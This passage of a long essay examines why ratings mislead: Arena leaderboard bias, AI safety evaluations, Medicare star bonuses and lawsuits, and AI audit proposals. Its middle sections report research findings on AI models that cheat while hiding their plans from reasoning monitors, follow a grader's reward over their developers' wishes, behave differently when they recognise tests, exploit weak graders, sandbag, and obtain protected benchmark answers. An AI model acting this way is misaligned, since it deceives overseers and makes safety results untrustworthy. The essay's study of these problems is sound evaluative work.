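|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard errors | 1,300 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1,308.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1,315 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 1,320 |

A rival who enters a single model with a true score of 1,310 has the better product but will rank below the best of ten about two-thirds of the time.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish the result of every version and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. As the table shows, the limit alone would leave more than half of the bias that testing ten versions produces. A rater could also remove the bias by discarding the private votes and scoring the chosen version again.

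When versions also differ in quality, choosing the best one is ordinary product development. In the researchers' simulation, picking the best of ten added about 100 points, far more than luck alone would add with a standard error of 10. But users benefit only if they get the version that earned the score, and Arena didn't guarantee that.

Developers also had unequal access to Arena's data. Google received an estimated 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. When the researchers trained a model on a mix containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a test built from similar requests was 49.9%, compared with 23.5% when the mix contained none. This doesn't show that Google or OpenAI trained their models that way, or that training on Arena data improved performance on other tasks.

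Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking and complained to Arena in November 2024 that its model appeared too rarely. The next month, Arena's organizers published a policy in which they promised consistent sampling, but the researchers say they kept seeing disparities. Their stake in the ranking calls for caution about their interpretation, though it matters less for simple counts such as Meta's 27 versions. They also acknowledge that private testing has legitimate uses and that Arena may have made its concessions to large developers gradually, without a plan to favor them.

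### Training that hides the problem

A score can also improve because a model has learned to hide what it is doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model in training when its written reasoning showed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but left its plans out of the reasoning.

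Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it had become more honest. Nursing homes that stopped recording falls looked safer in the same way. The researchers advise developers against putting strong pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning, but a safety index that counted admitted cheating against a model would give developers a reason to apply such pressure.

Training can also teach a model to aim at whatever the grader rewards. This is normally hard to detect because the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI separated what the grader rewards from what the developer wants, 凤凰网科技 reports. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders value honesty but that the grader rewards finishing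 the task, even by lying. The other copy learned the reverse.

Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a certain file, but could finish its task only by editing it. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This version mostly followed the grader, even when it believed the leaders wanted something else. A good score from such a model shows that it has worked out what the test rewards, and may be a poor guide to what it will do when nobody is grading.

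Models also get better at spotting tests as training goes on. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from Apollo, reports that the share of cases in which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one training run. Some of the training meant to make o3 better behaved at least doubled its awareness of being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios very similar to some it had used in training. The share in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the later part of its training. A developer who trains a model on test-like scenarios to make it safer can therefore ruin those scenarios as a test.

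### How often models recognize a test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways, which give very different figures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used three of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a finished transcript came from a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as intended. They also searched for "metagaming", reasoning about how someone will oversee or judge the answer.

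| | Real conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The first row shows that the tests are easy to recognize, often from a cue as simple as an exam-style question, but not that the model thought about being tested while it worked. In the reward hacking tests, its reasoning mentioned an alignment test only 1.2% of the time, although it often considered how its work would be judged.

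Written reasoning can leave things out, so Anthropic also examines a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed the model's behavior. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows only the 43% can't tell whether Mythos 5.2's results deserve more or less trust than they appear to.

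Some Chinese models also recognize safety tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that a lab called Neo Research found this behavior in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

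### Better or worse behavior in tests

An English hospital that brought in extra staff for a measurement week looked better that week than it was for the rest of the year. If AI models always behaved better when they were aware of being tested, raters could treat every safety score as a best case. Early evidence fit this pattern. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo found that a model's reasoning about being tested reduced its covert misbehavior, according to Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other*.

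Newer results are less consistent. According to the same essay, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini took more unethical actions in artificial scenarios when it treated them as puzzles or tests of skill.

OpenAI found that tests can make models look worse than they are in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling agents only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Naming an objective for the test changed the results substantially, and a correct objective had the opposite effect from an incorrect one.

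An informal experiment on Anthropic's models fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. That sentence told the models what was being measured as well as that they were being tested.

| | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with it |
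|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 cheated 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the sentence and 7.6 times as often with it. A buyer who saw only the results with the sentence would greatly overestimate how much the new model had improved. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task for these two models. Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaws in a grader on a different task, though. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, even though it cheated only about a third as often on a larger set of tempting tasks.

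This problem can affect the ranking of models as well as their scores, because the error from awareness varies from model to model. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps between tests and real use in the models that most often stated an incorrect objective. A rater therefore can't correct for the error by subtracting the same number of points from every model.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also affect tests of dangerous abilities. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model might deliberately do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. Sometimes an evaluator is too uncertain to reach a conclusion. Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo gave strong evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving the result blank was more honest than giving a reassuring number, but a summary rating needs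 a way to show that a result is missing.

### Secret, unannounced and realistic tests

Secret test items make it harder to memorize answers but don't stop a model from recognizing a test. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the detector identified 98.9% and 99.5% of the transcripts from two private OpenAI tests, about the same as for public tests. Secrecy can also fail when a model has internet access. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a public test of web research and obtained its protected answers. Raters should still keep items private, since answers to public tests leak into papers and blog posts, but they shouldn't expect private items to produce natural behavior.

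Unannounced testing solves a different problem, which is that developers can prepare a special version of a model for the test. That becomes pointless if the rater buys access at a random time, like any other customer, and gets the model that customers use. This would address the mismatch that Singh and colleagues worried about on Arena. But the model can still recognize an exam-style question, even if the test is unannounced.

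Developers can make tests more realistic, but someone has to check that they are realistic enough. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that this check is hard without data from real use. A model that says nothing about being tested might have been fooled, or it might have recognized the test without saying so. To find out whether its silence is evidence that the test was realistic, researchers need to compare its behavior in the test with its behavior in deployment.

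### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues therefore take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts how often the replies contain each kind of misbehavior. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations to see how well the earlier counts predicted its behavior.

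Replaying real conversations removes most signs of a test. The detector labeled 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones. Among types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half between models, replays also predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got 7 right.

Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service that OpenAI can probably reduce. A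 more basic limit is that a sample can miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that may have changed since the original run. The researchers had another AI model imitate the results of those actions, using the original records and code. When a judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. It chose a basic imitation 11.6% of the time.

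The main drawback for a public rating is that the developer owns the conversations. Medicare could check nursing homes' reports of falls against hospital bills, which the homes didn't control, but an outside rater has no access to ChatGPT's records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. Predictions based on about 100,000 of these conversations were typically within a factor of three of the real rates. But the errors were about 37 times larger in six categories connected with agents than in the others.

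The researchers also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. A private rater could do the same. Their ranking agreed with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, on 53 of 55 pairs. Everyday failures such as making things up may determine both rankings, which makes the agreement less reassuring. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favored OpenAI's other models, though replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the order.

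OpenAI now combines several of these methods. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, replays of real conversations, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior. Combining them is sensible because each method can catch failures that the others miss, but OpenAI still runs them itself and chooses what to publish.

### Letting outsiders in

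Outside evaluators could check that work if developers gave them access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement beginning in early December 2026. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI, read some models' full reasoning and examine a selection of internal tests. They will take no payment from OpenAI, which will cover the computing costs.

OpenAI must approve the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce controls the rest of its report, and it plans to list what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. An unredacted version will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

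Three other assessors have signed similar agreements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but argues they fall short of the "employee-level access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Even so, its staff will be able to compare OpenAI's tests with the reasoning behind the models' answers, which nobody compiling an index from public documents can do. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the terms.

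## When a rating carries money or legal force

Medicare pays private health insurers more for high star ratings, whereas governments don't yet pay AI companies according to a safety grade. About 35 million people get their Medicare coverage through private plans, known as Medicare Advantage. CMS rates each insurer's contracts from one to five stars, in half-star steps, and pays bonuses for those with at least four. KFF, a health policy research organization, estimates in *Medicare Will Spend More Than $13 Billion on the Medicare Advantage Quality* (2026) that these bonuses will cost at least $13.4 billion in 2026, up from $3.0 billion in 2015.

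The rating combines about 40 measures, such as cancer screening, flu vaccination, customer service and members' opinions of their plan. CMS turns each result into one to five stars, takes a weighted average and rounds it to the nearest half star. Every year it recalculates each measure's cut points between star levels. The number of contracts with at least four stars fell from 261 in 2025 to 209 in 2026, mainly because of new cut points.

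### What four stars are worth

Insurers don't get the bonus as a separate check. Medicare sets a benchmark, the most it will pay for a member in a given county, based on what traditional Medicare spends there. The insurer submits a bid, its estimated cost of providing standard coverage. If the bid is below the benchmark, the insurer also gets part of the difference, called a rebate:

payment = bid + rebate share × (benchmark − bid)

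In most counties, a four-star rating raises the benchmark by five percentage points. Suppose a hypothetical insurer has 500,000 members in counties where traditional Medicare spends $12,000 per person a year and the benchmark is normally 100% of that. The insurer bids $10,500. Its rebate share is 65%, or 70% if it has at least 4.5 stars.

| Per member, per year | 3.5 stars | 4 stars | 4.5 stars |
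|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | $12,000 | $12,600 | $12,600 |
| Benchmark minus bid | $1,500 | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| Rebate | $975 | $1,365 | $1,470 |
| Total payment | $11,475 | $11,865 | $11,970 |

Going from 3.5 to four stars brings in $390 more per member, or $195 million a year. Going from four to 4.5 stars adds only $52.5 million. These figures are somewhat low, since KFF's totals imply an average of about $560 per member in plans that receive a bonus. In some urban counties, four stars raise the benchmark by ten percentage points instead of five.

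A tiny change in the score can decide who gets this money. Suppose all 40 measures count equally and the insurer has 149 stars across them. Its average is 3.725, which rounds down to 3.5. One more star on any measure brings the average to 3.75, which rounds up to four, a difference worth $195 million to this insurer.

Medicare also pays some insurers more when it has no rating for them than when it has a mediocre one. Contracts that are too new or too small to have stars get a benchmark increase of 3.5 points, while a contract with 3.5 stars gets none. In 2026, the insurer Centene receives a bonus only for unrated contracts. Leapfrog, by contrast, punished hospitals that had no survey data.

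### A lawsuit over one phone call

CMS has test callers phone insurers' call centers. Healthcare Finance News reports that one unsuccessful call is enough to keep a call center from getting five stars on that measure. UnitedHealthcare got four stars because of a single eight-minute call, and the lower score reduced the overall rating of several of its contracts.

But CMS's caller never asked a required introductory question, and under CMS's own guidelines the call shouldn't have counted. On November 22, 2024, a federal judge in Texas ordered CMS to recalculate the ratings without that call, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare wins 2025 star ratings lawsuit requiring CMS to recalculate results*. The judge didn't accept UnitedHealthcare's other claim, that CMS had held it to a stricter standard than its competitor Elevance, Healthcare Dive reports. CMS appealed but later dropped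 the appeal, according to Healthcare Finance News' *CMS withdraws appeal of UnitedHealth's star ratings lawsuit*.

UnitedHealthcare's complaint was fair. Still, almost any scoring mistake is worth a lawsuit when one failed call can lower a rating by a star and losing that star can cost an insurer millions.

Humana was less successful. One of its largest contracts fell from 4.5 stars to 3.5, and in 2026 the company has 20% of Medicare Advantage members but gets only 11% of the bonus money. It argued that CMS should have held a public consultation before adopting a policy on callbacks. Another federal judge in Texas rejected that argument in 2025, and Humana has appealed.

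### Clover gains a star

Until 2026, insurers won only when CMS had broken its own guidelines, according to Groom Law Group, a law firm. Clover Health instead challenged CMS's right to use certain measures. On May 27, 2026, a federal judge in Georgia ruled for Clover on 20 of them. Ten relied on kinds of data the law doesn't allow CMS to use for the stars. Those ten included three measures of whether patients take their drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol. CMS had adopted the other ten, among them flu vaccination and fall prevention, without the public consultation the law requires.

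Clover said its low rating had cost it about $120 million and asked for four stars. The recalculation raised its rating from 3.5 stars to 4.5, though its care for the period hadn't changed. The ruling was about what the law allows, so it isn't evidence that the 20 measures were poor signs of quality.

CMS then recalculated every insurer's rating using only the three data sources the judge considered lawful, and let each contract keep the higher of its old and new ratings. Two contracts with four stars may therefore have earned them on different sets of measures. Analysts saw essentially no change in average ratings except for Clover's, according to Parduhn's *CMS recalculates Medicare Advantage stars after Clover lawsuit loss* (2026).

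After Clover won its case, Elevance sued CMS for using one method for Clover and another for everyone else, which Elevance says cost it $115 million (Parduhn, *Elevance sues CMS after Medicare Advantage stars recalculation*, 2026). The difference probably comes from the ten measures that CMS had adopted without consultation, since many of them use the permitted data sources and could stay in everyone else's ratings. Two more insurers, SCAN and Alignment, sued for the same reason (Parduhn, *‘The system is undeniably broken’*, 2026). CMS appealed the Clover ruling in July (Halleman, *CMS appeals Clover MA stars lawsuit*, 2026).

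Insurers went back to court over the 2027 ratings in October. Alignment, which had told investors it would take every available action to improve its scores, sued CMS (Parduhn, *Alignment sues CMS over 2027 Medicare Advantage star ratings crash*, 2026). Centene sued too (Parduhn, *Centene sues the CMS over 2027 Medicare Advantage star ratings*, 2026). By December, Healthcare Dive's *Tracking Medicare Advantage star ratings lawsuits* (2026) described a "flood" of cases threatening the scoring system.

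Some of these suits correct real mistakes, and a public agency should have to follow the law. But insurers sue over ratings they consider too low, and nobody has a similar reason to sue over a rating that is too high. Even if judges decide every case correctly, the remaining errors will tend to favor insurers.

### Did the bonuses improve care?

There is only weak evidence that members got better care, which might have justified the lawsuits and billions in bonuses. Researchers used insurance claims from 2009 to 2018 to compare about 3.8 million people in Medicare Advantage with about 4.0 million in commercial plans, which had no such bonuses. They measured how nine measures of care changed in each group after the bonuses began in 2012.

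Overall quality didn't change significantly under the Medicare Advantage quality bonus program. Relative to commercial plans, four measures improved, four got worse and one showed no clear change, according to Healthcare Dive. HealthPayerIntelligence's *MA Quality Bonus Program Did Not Boost Overall Performance Quality* reports that breast cancer screening rose by 8.4 percentage points, while management of rheumatoid arthritis fell by 9 points.

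Patients' use of statins and diabetes drugs also declined relative to commercial plans, even though both were still in the star ratings in 2026. That doesn't fit well with the idea that insurers improved the care that counted toward their stars and neglected the rest. Commercial insurers may also have improved during those years for their own reasons, which would hide some of the bonuses' benefit, but a program this expensive should still have produced a clearer gain.

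Larger bonuses weren't associated with better quality either. University of Michigan researchers found that double bonuses cost $3.43 billion in their first three years and were associated only with more plans on offer, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study*. Plans in double-bonus counties started with higher quality and reached four stars sooner, so they may have had less to gain from improving further.

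Members benefit from some of the money, because insurers can spend it on extras such as dental care or lower premiums, but a government could pay for such extras without a rating.

### Changing the measures changes the budget

*CMS finalizes Medicare Advantage star ratings overhaul* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that in April 2026 CMS cut almost a dozen measures from the star ratings and went back to an older, more generous bonus system. The changes first affect the 2029 ratings. CMS had sensible reasons for the cuts. Some measures were administrative, and others no longer separated good plans from bad ones. KFF estimates that the changes will cost an additional $18.6 billion over ten years, partly because more plans will qualify for bonuses.

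When CMS decides whether to count customer service, it is therefore also deciding how to spend public money. Insurers have a reason to lobby over each measure, and their best arguments will often be about measurement quality. Some of those arguments will be right. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, also thinks the stars include too many measures. Outsiders can't easily tell whether CMS dropped a measure because it was uninformative or because it cost insurers money.

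Ending the bonuses would be politically difficult, although the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2018 that it would save almost $100 billion over ten years. UnitedHealth alone will get $3.9 billion in bonuses in 2026 and would probably object, as would members who lost extra benefits.

The four-star threshold also means that an insurer with an average of 3.7 gains far more from one additional star on a measure than an insurer at 3.3 or 4.0. If insurers respond to this, their averages should bunch just above 3.75, much as English ambulance times bunched just under eight minutes. Checking this requires the averages before rounding, because the number of four-star contracts doesn't show how close each insurer was to the threshold. If payments rose steadily with the score, insurers would have less reason to aim just above 3.75, and a single phone call would be worth much less.

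### What would give an AI grade similar force?

An AI safety grade could matter this much if a law, an insurer or a large customer made something valuable depend on it. One candidate comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by OpenAI's former policy chief, Miles Brundage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published when AVERI launched, proposes that outside auditors get secure access to confidential information, check whether developers' claims about safety and security are true, and compare their practices with relevant standards.

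The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1, the suggested baseline for the industry, is a time-limited audit. Fortune (2026) compares it to the limited-access outside testing that AI companies already allow. Level 2 is the near-term goal. At Level 4, auditors would check continuously and use methods that work even if the developer tries to deceive them.

These levels grade how thorough the audit was, not how safe the company is. An auditor working at Level 4 could conclude that a developer's safety claims are false. The advantages are that nobody has to decide how to weigh bioweapons testing against child safety, and that a developer can't raise its level by training a model to do well on a benchmark. But a customer could easily mistake "Level 3" for a safety grade. If a government required Level 3 audits of its suppliers, those companies would have to open their records, but someone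 would still have to act on what the auditors found.

Other schemes have legal or commercial consequences, or would if adopted, but none gives a developer or model a single safety grade.

| Scheme | Who assesses what | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Developers assess their models' risks, and the European Commission supervises them | No grade | Fines for breaking the rules |
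| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | The provider or an outside body assesses the AI system | Pass or fail | A system that fails can't go on the EU market |
| California's SB 813 (2025 bill) | State-approved private bodies would assess AI products | Certificate | A defense in lawsuits over harm |
| AIUC-1, a private standard | Auditors assess AI agents | Certificate | Easier access to insurance |
| FedRAMP, for US federal buyers | Assessors check the security of cloud services | Authorization | Federal agencies can use the service |

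The one number with legal force in the European Union's AI Act measures a model's size. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A company could avoid the presumption by training with slightly less computing power, though the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

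The Act requires a "conformity assessment" for high-risk uses. For many of these, including deciding who gets a loan, the provider can do the assessment itself. This is similar to nursing homes reporting their own falls, except that the company also decides whether it passes. Fortune, however, describes the assessment as an external check, and reports that some people read the Act and its accompanying code of practice as implying a need for independent auditors.

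California's bill came closest to creating a grade with the force of Medicare's fourth star, because a certificate could have affected who pays when an AI product hurts someone. But if developers can choose among several certifiers, a strict certifier may lose business. The state's current law on advanced AI requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't assign grades.

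Insurers have a better reason to be accurate, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they have little past data on AI accidents, and no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe. They are therefore better able to grade everyday failures than the extreme risks that many safety researchers worry about. Government buyers could also require good results, but FedRAMP mostly covers information security rather than how a model behaves.

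Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no established way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. An insurer can at least argue in court about whether a caller asked the right question. If a contract depended on a model's "alignment score", the two sides might not agree on what evidence would settle a dispute.

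### A judgment in writing

Assessors can instead write down their conclusion, their reasons and how confident they are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, has done this for several parts of Anthropic's risk reports. In the second report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low".

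Even this short rating distracted from the rest of the document. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that most news coverage led with the change to "low". In its view, the more serious disclosure was that for eleven months Anthropic hadn't run its filters against bioweapons requests on contractors' conversations. Someone who looked only at the misalignment rating would have missed this.

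The rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also rests on a long argument with eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Some claims are more tentative. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

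METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

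If METR had published only a grade, it would have had to grade either the risk, which it thought was low, or the evidence, which it thought was poor. An average of the two would have been useless, because a reader who saw a C couldn't tell whether the models were moderately dangerous or probably safe for now but backed by weak evidence.

The reason for a low risk also affects how long it will stay low. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is the chance that a model is capable of causing one, times the chance that it would try, times the chance that safeguards fail. With invented figures for two developers:

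| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Model is capable | 2% | 50% |
| Would try, if capable | 50% | 10% |
| Safeguards fail | 50% | 10% |
| **Risk now** | **0.5%** | **0.5%** |
| **Risk if the next model is 80% likely to be capable** | **20%** | **0.8%** |

Both developers would get the same grade today, but if only capability changes, A's next model will be 25 times as risky as B's. METR's reasons suggest that Anthropic's situation is closer to A's than to B's, so a customer or regulator should want a new assessment before each much more capable model. If they saw only a "low" rating with no explanation, they would have no reason to ask for one.

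Two other METR reviews, of Anthropic's sections on the risks of AI automating research, also combine agreement with serious objections. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model couldn't automate research in key fields.

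In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Models can cross such a threshold before they become dangerous, and readers would still want to know that they had.

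Written reviews have their own weaknesses. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed it, though it did neither. The November assessment was based on much better access, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they have to trust its judgment.

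Reviews are also hard to compare, because one assessor's "low" may be another's "moderate". A government can't put three pages of reservations into a payment formula, but it could give a review legal force by requiring developers to answer each objection publicly before releasing a model. Assessors could make reviews easier to compare by printing AVERI's levels beside the written conclusion. METR called the risk low in both October and November but had seen far more evidence the second time, and the levels could show that difference.
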